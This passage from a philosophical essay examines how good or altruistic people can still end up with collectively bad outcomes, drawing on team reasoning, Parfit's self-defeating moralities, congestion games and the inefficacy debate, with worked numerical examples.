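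Sugden's theory depends on trust more openly. His players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, such as a public announcement or an established convention. Bacharach's players may act without that assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma they may even cooperate with someone who is certain to defect, if that raises the combined payoff, while Sugden's players will not knowingly accept such a loss. On either theory, Whiff needs to be confident about how Poof thinks, not directly about what Poof will do. That can be an improvement, since people may know that they belong to the same crew or family without having discussed the problem they face.

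The experimental evidence for team reasoning is mixed. Colman and Gold describe five games in which most players chose the collectively best option, as team reasoning predicts, even though it was not a Nash equilibrium. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments to test team reasoning against a rival theory, which holds that people assume others think less deeply than they do. One experiment supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival theory.

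It is also unclear why a rational person should think as part of a team. Bacharach thought that whether people do so is a matter of psychology, not choice. Sugden thought that people could choose to but that rationality did not require it. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show that team thinking is the best way to achieve a person's ends, because whoever made that argument would first have to settle whether the individual's ends or the group's are the ones that count. They think a moral argument is more promising. If they are right, being good might include a readiness to think as "we", which a person could lack while caring deeply about everyone's welfare.

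### The Altruist's Dilemma

The philosopher Max Khan Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, describes a larger group of altruists who lack this readiness. Henry, a new graduate, wants to do as much good as he can and hopes to campaign for political reform. He asks for advice from an organisation called Doing the Best We Can, which Hayward models on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others. The organisation agrees that the reform would be immensely valuable, but points out that it would take many people and that not enough are likely to join. It therefore concludes that Henry would do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away.

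Then Henry realises that many of his most able and committed contemporaries have received the same advice. If they had all campaigned, they would have had a good chance of success. The reform is unlikely mainly because the people who could achieve it have each concluded that it is unlikely.

Equal odds led Whiff and Poof to the better equilibrium in Regan's case, but they can lead Henry and his friends to the worse one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reform worth 100 units of good needs all ten members of the group to campaign, and each could instead do 4 units of good by donating. Henry does more good in expectation by campaigning only if the chance that all nine others will join is above 4 percent. If they decide independently, each must be about 70 percent likely to join. If Henry has no idea what they will do and gives each a 50 percent chance of joining, the chance that all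 nine join is 1 in 512. The expected value of campaigning is then about 0.2, so he donates. The others reason the same way, and the group achieves 40 units instead of 100.

Defenders of effective altruism, such as Brian Berkey, reply that if political reform is the best way to do good, their principles already support it. That is true when each person expects the others to campaign. But when each expects the others to donate, the same principles lead them all to donate. In both cases, everyone's expectations come true.

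Hayward thinks it would not work for the organisation simply to advise everyone to campaign, because Henry's friends follow only advice that they can see is rational, and at the existing odds the rational choice is to donate. He allows that an adviser can break a tie between equally good options, but there is no tie here. He seems to dismiss the idea too quickly. If the advice were public, and each of the ten came to think that the others were more than 70 percent likely to follow it, campaigning would become the best choice for each of them without any deception. They would need a reason to think so, however. The organisation could give them one if its members had usually acted on its advice before, but a new organisation might not be able to.

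Hayward argues that Henry has two kinds of moral reason. One is to do the most good he can, given what others are likely to do. The other, which Hayward adapts from team reasoning, is to play his part in the best thing that all of them could do together. Following the second is best only if enough of the others follow it too. If Henry campaigns while everyone else donates, the world loses the 4 units of good that his donation would have done. So the original problem remains, because Henry must now predict whether the others will act on their team reasons. Hayward accepts this, and concludes that neither kind of reason always takes priority.

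Hayward's remedy is to make people default cooperators, who do their part in certain kinds of joint project without working out the odds each time. Once Henry can rely on the others to campaign, he has both kinds of reason to join them. Hayward wants organisations and social norms to mark out where people should cooperate by default, and he takes trade unions as a model of the solidarity this needs. He would also use social and legal sanctions against altruists who leave a joint project because they think they can do more good elsewhere. Governments usually justify sanctions as a restraint on selfishness, but the ten campaigners might need them too. If each thinks every other member 75 percent likely to stay, campaigning has an expected value of about 7.5, and all of them stay. If a rumour lowers that probability to 65 percent, the expected value falls to about 2, and all ten give up the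 campaign even though each wants only the best for everyone.

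## When people care about others only in part

Henry and his friends counted everyone's welfare equally, which hardly anyone does. Most people would give up a little to spare a stranger a large loss, but they would not give up a dollar just so that a stranger could have it. The altruism weight, *w* in Gold and Colman's algebra, is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff, leaving 1 − *w* for their own. A selfish person has a weight of 0 and a perfect altruist 1/2. If your weight is 1/4, you value a dollar in someone else's pocket a third as much as a dollar in your own.

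Partial altruists often do better than egoists and worse than perfect altruists, but in some games they do worse than both.

### How much altruism is enough

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates alone loses 1.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 to you, and defecting is worth

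3(1 − *w*) − *w* = 3 − 4*w*.

If the other player defects, defecting is worth 0 to you, and cooperating is worth

−(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 4*w* − 1.

Cooperating is better in both cases if *w* is above 1/4, so two players with a weight of 0.3 no longer face a dilemma. In this game, cooperating always lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so you need to value their gain only a little more than a third as much as your own.

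Now suppose that a player who cooperates alone loses 4 instead of 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating still lowers your payoff by only 1, and it raises theirs by 6, from −4 to 2, so you should cooperate if your weight is above 1/7. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers your payoff by 4 and raises theirs by only 3, so even a perfect altruist would defect. The game is therefore an assurance game for any weight between 1/7 and 1/2.

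Altruism still helps, because it lowers the trust players need. A player with a weight of *w* should cooperate if they think the other player's chance of cooperating is above (4 − 7*w*)/3. This threshold is 75 percent for a weight of 1/4, but only about 17 percent for a perfect altruist.

Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, asks whether any kind of altruist is immune to prisoner's dilemmas. Regan proved that perfect altruists are, because they share all their aims. But altruists who weigh their own payoff and the other person's even slightly unequally can face these dilemmas.

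Tilley's example concerns two people who are a little too generous. Each gives a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's, and each must choose C or D. If both choose C, they get $20 each, and if both choose D, they get $19 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players would both choose C and get $20. The generous players reason as follows:

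- If the other chooses C, choosing D is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22, and choosing C is worth 20.
- If the other chooses D, choosing D is worth 19, and choosing C is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18.

So both choose D, each hoping to enrich the other, and both end up with $19. If the $40 instead went to the player who chose D, the same arithmetic would lead two slightly too selfish people, each putting a weight of 0.45 on the other's money, to both choose D. A weight that is more than enough for one dilemma can therefore be too small for another.

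Tilley concludes that we can expect plenty of prisoner's dilemmas in the real world, because few people have exactly equal weights. But the dilemmas are fairly mild for people whose weights are nearly equal. In a symmetric game, the definition of a prisoner's dilemma implies that each player loses at most 1 − 2*w* times the gap between the best and worst payoffs when both defect. With a weight of 0.45 and a gap of $40, the loss must be below $4. For selfish players, it could be almost $40.

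### When selfish people would have done better

Altruism can also cause problems that selfish people would not have had. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, shows two ways this can happen. In the first, altruism creates a coordination problem.

Suppose two students are preparing for an exam graded on a curve, so each student's grade depends on how the other does. With invented payoffs, the game might look like this.

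| | Other studies | Other relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| You study | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| You relax | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

For selfish students, studying is better whatever the other does, so both study and get 1 each. But a considerate student who expects the other to relax will notice that studying would push their friend to the bottom of the class. Studying is then worth (1 − *w*) − 2*w*, or 1 − 3*w*, which is less than the 0 from relaxing if *w* is above 1/3. In that case, if each expects the other to relax, both relax and get nothing, although both would have studied if they had expected the other to. For perfect altruists, who care about the total, the outcomes are worth 2 if both study, 0 if both relax and −1 if only one studies. This has the same structure as Regan's case, and the students face it only because they care about each other.

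Tilley describes an even simpler case. Two players each choose C or D. If they make the same choice, they get $9 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players always choose C and collect $18 between them. Players who weigh both payoffs equally can only choose by guessing what the other will do, and if they guess wrong they get only $10 between them.

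Corts also finds that people who care about others, but care about themselves more, can do worse than selfish people even without a coordination problem. This can happen when the players are in different positions. In an invented example, Anna and Ben draw water from the same pond. Anna can lend Ben her pump, which would lower her payoff slightly. Ben can take a moderate amount of water, or he can drain the pond, which would lower Anna's payoff by 10. Draining it with a bucket takes more effort than it is worth to him, but draining it with a pump is easy. Anna's payoff is listed first.

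| | Ben takes a moderate amount | Ben drains the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the pump | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anna lends the pump | 9, 4 | −1, 10 |

If both are selfish, Anna keeps the pump, Ben takes a moderate amount, and their payoffs total 11. If both are perfect altruists, Anna lends the pump, Ben still takes a moderate amount, and the total is 13. But suppose each has a weight of 1/3, and so values the other's payoff half as much as their own. Anna will lend the pump regardless of what she expects Ben to do. If Ben then drains the pond, he gains 6 and Anna loses 10, which he counts as only 5. So he drains it, and the total falls to 9.

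The same thing happens for any shared weight between 1/4 and 3/8. In that range, Anna is kind enough to give Ben the means to harm her, but Ben is not kind enough to refrain. Making both slightly more altruistic would solve the problem, and so would making both slightly less altruistic. This complicates Premise 2, because improving everyone's character can make the group worse off before it makes it better off.

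### Altruists in traffic

Some of the most exact results about partial altruism concern traffic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, was interested in how engineers should program self-driving cars that share the roads with selfish human drivers. In his model, selfish drivers take whichever route is quickest for them, while altruistic drivers also count the delay they cause everyone else. If all drivers are altruistic, total travel time is as low as it can be. But if only some are, it can be higher than if everyone were selfish.

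A version of Brown's example shows how. Suppose that 1,000 people drive to work and there are three roads:

- Road 1 always takes 19 minutes.
- Road 2 takes one minute for every 50 drivers on it.
- Road 3 always takes 10 minutes, but only half of the drivers have access to it.

If everyone is selfish, the 500 drivers with access to Road 3 use it, the other 500 use Road 2, and every journey takes 10 minutes.

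Now suppose that the 500 drivers without access to Road 3 become altruists. With 500 cars on Road 2, each car adds a fiftieth of a minute to about 500 other journeys, or 10 minutes in total. An altruist therefore counts a journey on Road 2 as 20 minutes, 10 for themselves and 10 for others, and switches to Road 1. But as altruists leave Road 2, it becomes faster than Road 3, and selfish drivers move over until it is as slow as before. The altruists end up spending 19 minutes on Road 1, the selfish drivers spend 10 minutes on Road 2, and Road 3 is empty. The average journey has gone from 10 minutes to 14.5, and nobody's journey is shorter.

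The altruists go wrong because they assume no one else will change routes. An altruist who foresaw that a selfish driver would fill the gap would have stayed on Road 2. So the altruists could avoid the loss by predicting better, without caring any more or less about other people.

If Road 1 took 20 minutes, the average could rise to 15, which is 50 percent worse than if everyone were selfish. Brown proves that this is the worst possible result when delays rise in proportion to traffic, at least in networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. By comparison, when everyone is selfish, total travel time is never more than a third above the best achievable, and in this sense partial altruism is worse than complete selfishness.

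The possible harm is greatest when half the drivers are altruistic. If 10 percent or 90 percent are altruistic, travel time can be at most 10 percent longer than if all drivers were selfish. The limit is higher when delays grow more steeply with traffic. If delays depend on the fourth power of traffic, travel can take up to three times as long with half the drivers altruistic as with all of them selfish. Brown notes that congestion tolls can cause similar harm if some drivers ignore them, because a toll makes selfish drivers behave as if they cared about the delay they cause.

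Brown's worst-case bounds give the greatest harm that altruists could do on any network of this kind, but they don't estimate how much harm altruists would do in an actual city. His example depends on the altruists being unable to use Road 3. If they could, they would all take it, and every journey would take 10 minutes or less.

Hill and Brown (2024) show in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that replacing selfish drivers with altruists never increases total travel time if the road network meets three conditions. The network must consist of roads joined end to end or side by side, all drivers must have access to the same routes, and drivers must be free to combine roads in every way the layout allows. A no-turn sign would break the last condition. In one of the paper's counterexamples, drivers on one road cannot continue onto another, and turning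 half of the drivers into altruists raises total travel time from 4 units to 5.

An ordinary street grid does not meet the first condition, because cross streets connect its routes. So the guarantee covers few real cities, though altruistic drivers may still help in many others.

### Beyond traffic

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study large populations in which everyone chooses between two options. Some people are selfish, and the rest want to raise total welfare. They find that the altruists can make things worse only if there are enough of them and each extra cooperator adds more to total welfare than the last.

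The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 21 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 22. As in the earlier game with a loss of 4, cooperating alone leaves a player much worse off. Average welfare is 20 if nobody cooperates and 21 if everybody does, but it falls as low as 16 in between, when about 47 percent cooperate.

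Suppose that exactly 47 percent of the population is cooperating, which puts welfare at a local minimum. Each altruist considers whether one more cooperator, or one fewer, would raise welfare. Near the minimum, such a small change has almost no effect, so neither option seems to help and nobody changes their behavior. The population is then 20 percent worse off than if everyone had been selfish and defected.

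A real population would probably not stay there for long. If a few more people cooperated, every altruist would see that further cooperation helped, and cooperation would start to spread. If a few people stopped, the altruists would see that further cooperation did harm, and they would defect. The population is more likely to get stuck at the start, when nobody is cooperating. One extra cooperator then lowers total welfare, so altruists defect just as selfish people do. The population gets 20 instead of 21, the same as it would without altruism.

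In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) calculate how bad the worst equilibrium can be in several kinds of game as players become more altruistic. The table converts some of their results to the altruism weight. A figure of 2 means the worst equilibrium can be twice as bad as the best possible outcome, and a figure of 1 means every equilibrium is ideal.

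| Game | Selfish (*w* = 0) | Partly altruistic (*w* = 1/4) | Perfectly altruistic (*w* = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes through a network, with delays proportional to traffic | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Sharing the cost of facilities among *n* players | *n* | 1.5*n* | No limit |
| Building facilities whose benefits overlap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing one of several facilities that are open to everyone | 1.33 | 1.2 | 1 |

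Altruism makes the worst case worse in the first two games, makes no difference to it in the third, and helps in the last. The first row does not conflict with Brown's finding that a fully altruistic population has the lowest possible travel time. Brown treats each driver as a negligible part of the traffic, while Chen and colleagues' players are each large enough to affect the others noticeably, which allows bad equilibria.

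Cost sharing is the most extreme case. Suppose ten households split the $1,000 annual cost of an old boiler, though a new one that could serve all of them would cost only $50. A selfish household is paying $100, so it leaves and pays for the new boiler, and the others soon follow. But a perfectly altruistic household sees that if it leaves alone, its neighbours will still pay $1,000 for the old boiler and the new one will add $50 to the total, so it stays. Every other household reasons the same way, so together they keep paying twenty times as much as they need to, and they would stay even if the old boiler cost a million dollars.

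Altruists are reluctant to leave an arrangement, good or bad, because they worry about the people they would leave behind. Chen and colleagues find that altruism improves their limit on the best equilibrium even in the two games where it makes the worst one worse. In the routing game, for example, the limit falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 for perfect altruists. Altruism therefore widens the range of results that can last, and the outcome depends more on where people start and whether they can move together, which the ten households could arrange in one short meeting.

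Like Brown's results, the figures in the table are worst-case limits, and most games and most equilibria will be better. The figures count against the guarantee reading of Premise 2, but much less against the evidence reading. Assessing the evidence reading would require finding out how often real situations resemble the boiler and how often they resemble the simple dilemma in which a weight of 1/4 is enough.

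### Looking after your own

A single weight is also too simple to describe most people, who care a great deal about a few others and much less about everyone else. Parents put their own children first, and most people think they should. Parfit first argued in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) that this kind of goodness can lead to the same trap as selfishness.

In his most extreme example, two parents who are strangers each have four children in mortal danger. The parents cannot communicate. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other does, each parent will have one more surviving child by saving their own. So both save their own, and two children live. If each had saved the other's children, six would have lived, three from each family.

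This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who may not care about themselves at all. A parent could escape it by giving another family's children a weight above 1/4, since saving three of them would then count for more than saving one of the parent's own. But Parfit doubted that loving parents could let their own child die for this reason. He thought it better on the whole that parents love their children this much, and accepted that the children would sometimes be worse off because of it.

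Cases with two parents are rare, but Parfit thought versions with many people were common. Suppose ten poor fishermen are trying to feed their children from a shrinking stock of fish. If one restricts his catch, his family loses 3 units of food this season, but the stock recovers enough to give all ten families 1 unit each later. His own children are 2 units worse off, so a devoted father doesn't restrict his catch. If all ten reason this way, every family ends up 7 units worse off than if all ten had restricted their catch.

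Parfit called a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. He argued that common-sense morality, on which people should give priority to their own children, friends, patients or fellow citizens, is self-defeating in this way. The fishermen's children all go hungry because each fisherman does the best he can for his own, not because the fishermen are weak or ignorant.

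Selfishness is self-defeating in the same sense, but Parfit did not think this refuted the view that it is rational to be selfish. That view concerns only what is best for each individual, and each prisoner does do better by defecting. Morality is different, he argued, because it is meant to answer how we should all act, so he proposed revising common-sense morality. Under his revision, everyone should ideally set aside the priority they give to their own people whenever that would be better for all of those people. When some will not cooperate, each person should still do their part if they believe enough others will.

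"Enough" here means the smallest number of contributors for which each contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed. When four fishermen hold back, their children each lose 3 units and gain 4, so the number is four. A fisherman who expects at least three others to hold back should join them, even though his own children would get slightly more if he didn't.

Parfit's revised morality is therefore a form of conditional cooperation, which can fail when people expect too few others to cooperate. If each fisherman expects fewer than three others to hold back, the revised rule does not require any of them to do so, and they can all keep overfishing without breaking it.

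Critics have replied that common-sense morality never needed the revision. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, endorses the philosopher Arthur Kuflik's argument that ordinary morality already requires the fishermen to try to agree on a limit. Kuflik argues that, by the same morality, it would be unfair for any of them to fish without restraint while enough others hold back, even for his children's sake. Parfit accepted this point. Adams adds that morality gives people more aims than Parfit's examples allow for. A lawyer, for instance, should be loyal to a client and respect the client's wishes as well as advance the client's interests. A worse result for every client therefore does not prove that every lawyer has failed by the standards of ordinary morality.

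These replies may answer the charge that common-sense morality defeats itself, but they give less support to Premise 2. They show that good people would look for an agreement and keep to it. An agreement may well save the fish when the fishermen can meet. But the two parents cannot communicate, and fishermen on ten thousand boats from many countries may find it very hard to agree. Parfit himself pointed out that, under common-sense morality, people in these situations should make a joint promise if they could, because each person's promise would then help their own children.

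The problem can arise from a wish not to do harm as well as from love. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, discusses a case by the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie each know that an overpowering desire will lead them to kill three children. Each has one dose of a drug. Taking it yourself prevents one of your own killings, while giving it to the other person prevents two of theirs. Someone whose overriding aim is not to be a killer will take the drug, whatever the other does. If both take it, they kill two children each, four in total. If each had given their dose to the other, they would have killed one each, two in total.

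Hammerton thinks Parfit's revision solves this case too, and defends it against the complaint that it was devised only to handle awkward examples. In his view, it corrects the real mistake of judging acts one at a time and ignoring what people do together. But under the revised rule, Charlie should treat Debbie only if he believes she will treat him.

Much the same can happen whenever people have a duty to someone in particular, or are devoted to different good causes. If two prisoners leave the decision to their lawyers, and each lawyer does what is best for their own client, both clients get longer sentences than if neither lawyer had. Most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and if they all do so, the citizens of every country can end up worse off. Parfit was less forgiving of governments than of parents, because a father who could calmly let his child die to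 save three strangers might not be capable of loving the child, and governments have no such excuse. He thought governments ought to be able to set aside the priority they give to their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

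## When no single act makes a noticeable difference

Each of the ten fishermen could have given every other family an extra unit of fish by holding back. In many other cases of collective harm, one person's restraint would make no noticeable difference. If one driver in a city of millions neglects a faulty exhaust, the air gets worse by an amount nobody could detect. Even a driver who cares equally about everyone in the city may conclude that a repair would help no one, and spend the money on something else. If a million drivers do the same, their combined exhaust can make people in the city ill.

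The driver might think this for either of two reasons. The harm may happen whatever any one driver does, which philosophers call overdetermination. Or each car may add to the harm, but too little for anyone to feel.

### Harm that would happen anyway

In Parfit's simplest example of overdetermination, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If either man had not fired, Parfit would still have died, so neither made him worse off. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concluded that morality must count the effects of what people do together. On this view, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

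By 1988, Parfit had withdrawn this view, writing that "the mistake was mine". He still thought the two men together acted wrongly, but he now judged each man by what he had reason to believe. A man who doesn't know about the other gunman expects his own shot to kill. If the two agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made the other more likely to shoot.

Conscientious people face harder cases when nobody has agreed to anything and everyone can see the harm coming. Parfit pictured their choices as a landscape in which higher ground is better. In Regan's case, two people who both choose the inferior option stand on the lower of two peaks, and either would make things worse by moving alone. When a harm would happen even if any one person stopped contributing to it, the contributors stand in a flat valley. Moving alone changes nothing there, so each should try to do better if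 there is even a slight chance that enough others will too.

But trying usually takes some money or effort, as Parfit admits. A driver who pays for a repair that helps nobody makes the world slightly worse, even though repairs by enough drivers would make it better. Good people can therefore get stuck in the worse outcome, as Whiff and Poof did.

### Drops of water and harmless torturers

In Parfit's example of the second structure, wounded people lie thirsty in a desert. Fanciullo's version, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, has 10,000 wounded people and 10,000 altruists, each with a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the wounded to share equally. One pint gives each wounded person about one extra drop, which nobody would notice, but if nobody pours, the wounded all stay thirsty.

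This case differs from overdetermination because the cart never fills, so every pint reaches the wounded. If the cart were already full, another pint would overflow and do no good.

The harmless torturers do the reverse. In what Parfit calls the bad old days, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine many times and caused that victim severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. With a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

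Parfit thought that each torturer does as much harm as in the bad old days, spread over more people. This requires that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice, which he believed. He argued that the wrong lies in the single act rather than in belonging to a group by imagining a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday and tries the button. The machines are already half primed. The uncle says lightning did it, but half of the torturers may have come to work after all. Pressing the button does the same thing to the victims either way, so Parfit saw no reason why it should be wrong in one case and harmless in the other.

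If Parfit is right, good people can avoid this kind of harm by multiplying a tiny effect by the number of people it reaches. Kindness alone may not prompt them to do so, because people feel little sympathy over a single drop of water. Parfit suggested imagining that the whole effect falls on one person. A driver might hesitate to use a car with a faulty exhaust if all the harm it spreads across a city fell on one neighbour. So Premise 2 may fail for people who are kind but don't do the arithmetic.

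### The chance of making a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse. He defends the individual's reason to hold back in another way, with an argument that has three premises:

1. When many acts together do harm, either some of them trigger it by crossing a threshold, or each makes a difference too small to notice, or both happen.
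2. Someone who doesn't know whether their act will trigger the harm must count the chance that it will. That expected harm equals an equal share of the total.
3. A harm that people feel cannot build up entirely from steps that make no difference to how anyone feels.

So every case of this kind involves some triggering, and people should refrain whenever the total harm would exceed the total benefit.

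Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the buyer's pleasure in eating it. A customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens. The expected effect of each purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken ordered, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for every customer.

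The order depends on the day's total, so the 25th customer is not the only one who matters. If that customer had stayed at home, the next one would have triggered the order.

| Chickens sold | Chickens ordered | Chickens ordered if one customer had stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 67 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 50 |

Customers make a difference only when the day's total sales are a multiple of 25, so every customer made a difference on the day with 50 sales and none did on the day with 67. One total in every 25 is a multiple of 25, so a customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

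In general, if *n* people act, causing a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. So if *B* is greater than *g*, each act's expected harm is greater than its benefit. If Kagan's premises were always true, conscientious people who did this calculation would never together do more harm than good in this way, and the problem would not affect Premise 2.

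To support his third premise, Kagan imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches. The victim says he is in no pain when every switch is off and in agony when every switch is on. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would give the same answer at the last setting as at the first. So his answer must change at some point from one setting to the next, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and anyone who flips a switch might cause that change.

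### Blurred thresholds and buffers

Julia Nefsky objected that some harms have no threshold to cross. Just as no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, there may be no particular switch at which the victim starts to suffer. Soon (2021), in *An intrapersonal, intertemporal solution to an interpersonal dilemma*, agrees that such cases are a problem for expected value reasoning. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and suggests that there may be no fact about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

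The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to Nefsky in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. The word "heap" is vague, but every grain still makes the pile bigger. This reply is persuasive if suffering has a definite amount at every setting, but someone who takes the puzzle seriously may deny that it does.

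The dispute matters less for most disasters than for faint pains. A fish stock, for example, may collapse after a definite number of catches, even if that number depends on the weather and nobody can know it in advance.

Budolfson (2018) raises a more practical objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Suppose Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour as fuel. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. Kagan's style of reasoning suggests that each purchase has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, an average of one shirt per purchase. But a customer who knows Richard's business can be almost certain that sales are nowhere near the threshold. If monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance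 that exactly 18,000 other shirts sell is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of a purchase is then less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains work in a similar way. Shops throw out or sell off some meat, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and budgets allow, whatever one shopper does. Even small buffers like these can absorb a single purchase if they are reliable. A customer who knows about them cannot assume that buying a chicken leads, on average, to one more chicken being produced.

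In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell argues that an act's lack of effect is not always a problem for a moral theory. If other people are certain to cause a harm whatever you do, it is sensible not to require a pointless sacrifice from you. The theory is at fault only if the people who successfully follow it cause the harm together.

By that test, the T-shirt buyers do well if they can see the sales figures. The buffer makes most purchases harmless and concentrates the harm in the one that leads to 5,000 more shirts. Customers can safely buy the first 18,000 shirts, and the next customer will know not to buy.

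The danger comes when people misjudge the buffer. Suppose each of 100 fishing crews can take an extra catch worth 1 unit, and a collapse of the stock would cost 1,000. According to a survey that has always been reliable, the stock can bear 200 extra catches, but this time the true figure is 80. Each crew has good reason to think its chance of causing a collapse is far below 1 in 1,000, so all 100 take the extra catch and the stock collapses. The crews acted well given what they knew, and none could have prevented the collapse alone. The guarantee reading of Premise 2 therefore fails even if everyone calculates correctly. The evidence reading depends on how often people's safety margins are as wide as they think.

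### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Some philosophers think an act can matter even if it changes nothing. Nefsky proposes that a pint of water can help to relieve the thirst of the wounded without making a difference to whether they get relief. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that any solution needs a practical reason of this kind at its core, which other moral considerations can then add to. Katz similarly argues that a purchase can help cause a harm even when there are far more purchases than it takes to cause it. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) argues that people can have a reason to refrain from an act because of an outcome that will happen anyway.

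If any of these views is right, the driver has a reason to repair the exhaust, but that reason may not be strong enough to justify the cost. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that Nefsky's account fails by the standards she applied to her rivals, one of which concerns the weight of the reason. Katz also considers the small size of a purchaser's contribution an unresolved problem. If a small inconvenience can outweigh the reason to do your share, that reason does little to support Premise 2.

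Soon compares cooperating with other people to carrying out a long personal project. Missing one piano lesson doesn't affect whether you learn to play, but if you skip every lesson for that reason, you never learn. People avoid this by committing to the project, and Soon thinks they can commit to the common good in the same way. This may keep good people going when they would otherwise give up, but it doesn't ensure that enough others will make the same commitment. Campaigning for a law instead raises the original problem again, because one campaigner or voter seldom changes the result.

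### What people would have done

Kagan accepts that a customer who knows a purchase will do no harm does nothing wrong by making it, but he thinks such knowledge is rare. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, disagrees, giving the example of a rich warlord who may buy the same number of weapons at almost any price. Every dealer knows that if they refuse to sell to him, another will.

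In Pinkert's main example, Ann and Ben each own a factory with 100 workers beside the same river. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish and ruin 100 people downstream. A factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. The table shows how many people keep their livelihoods.

| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
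| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

Ann and Ben would each pollute even if the other didn't, and both know this. Since Ben will pollute whatever Ann does, she saves 100 jobs by polluting, and the same is true of Ben. Judged by the consequences, neither acts wrongly, although together they needlessly ruin the fishing community.

Pinkert finds the fault in Ann's and Ben's characters. In his view, people should do what is best in the actual circumstances and also be disposed to do what would be best if others acted differently. Ann is permitted to pollute because Ben will, but she should be disposed to produce cleanly if he did. If both had this disposition and knew that the other had it, either could switch to clean production and the other would follow.

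Pinkert proves that the same holds for larger groups, as long as everyone knows the relevant facts and would still know them if others acted differently. When a group falls short of its best result, at least one member did not do their part in a plan that would have achieved it. If doing that part would have improved the result, that member acted wrongly. If not, the others would still have failed to complete the plan, so someone among them is at fault. Repeating this step reduces the group to two people, and he shows that at least one of them must be at fault.

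Premise 2 therefore holds if being good includes this disposition and people can see and respond to one another's choices. It can still fail when they choose simultaneously. Ben's record may give Ann good reason to expect him to pollute, and she cannot respond to a change of heart she doesn't see. She should produce cleanly only if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben will too. Agreeing beforehand to produce cleanly would solve the problem. The arms dealers could sign a contract that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Pinkert suggests that a dealer might stop selling just to show willingness to join a boycott, though he admits that a duty to send such signals needs further argument.

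Fanciullo looks for a similar fault in the altruists who keep their water. He replaces the other 9,999 altruists with machines that might each release a pint, and keeps the chance of success the same. Adding your own pint now seems pointless to him. It seems equally pointless if the others are people who don't care about the wounded but might slip and spill their water into the cart. He concludes that the original case troubles us because the altruists could have cooperated and didn't.

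Fanciullo argues that each altruist should intend to pour if, and only if, enough particular others intend the same. Once they all have this intention and know it, each person's pint makes a difference, because the others would keep theirs if that person backed out. Anyone who cares more about the wounded than about a pint of water should want that power to help, and so should form the intention. Fanciullo accepts that this is only a starting point, because in real cases people rarely know what others intend. They may also have to announce their own intentions, encourage others, or protest against those who refuse.

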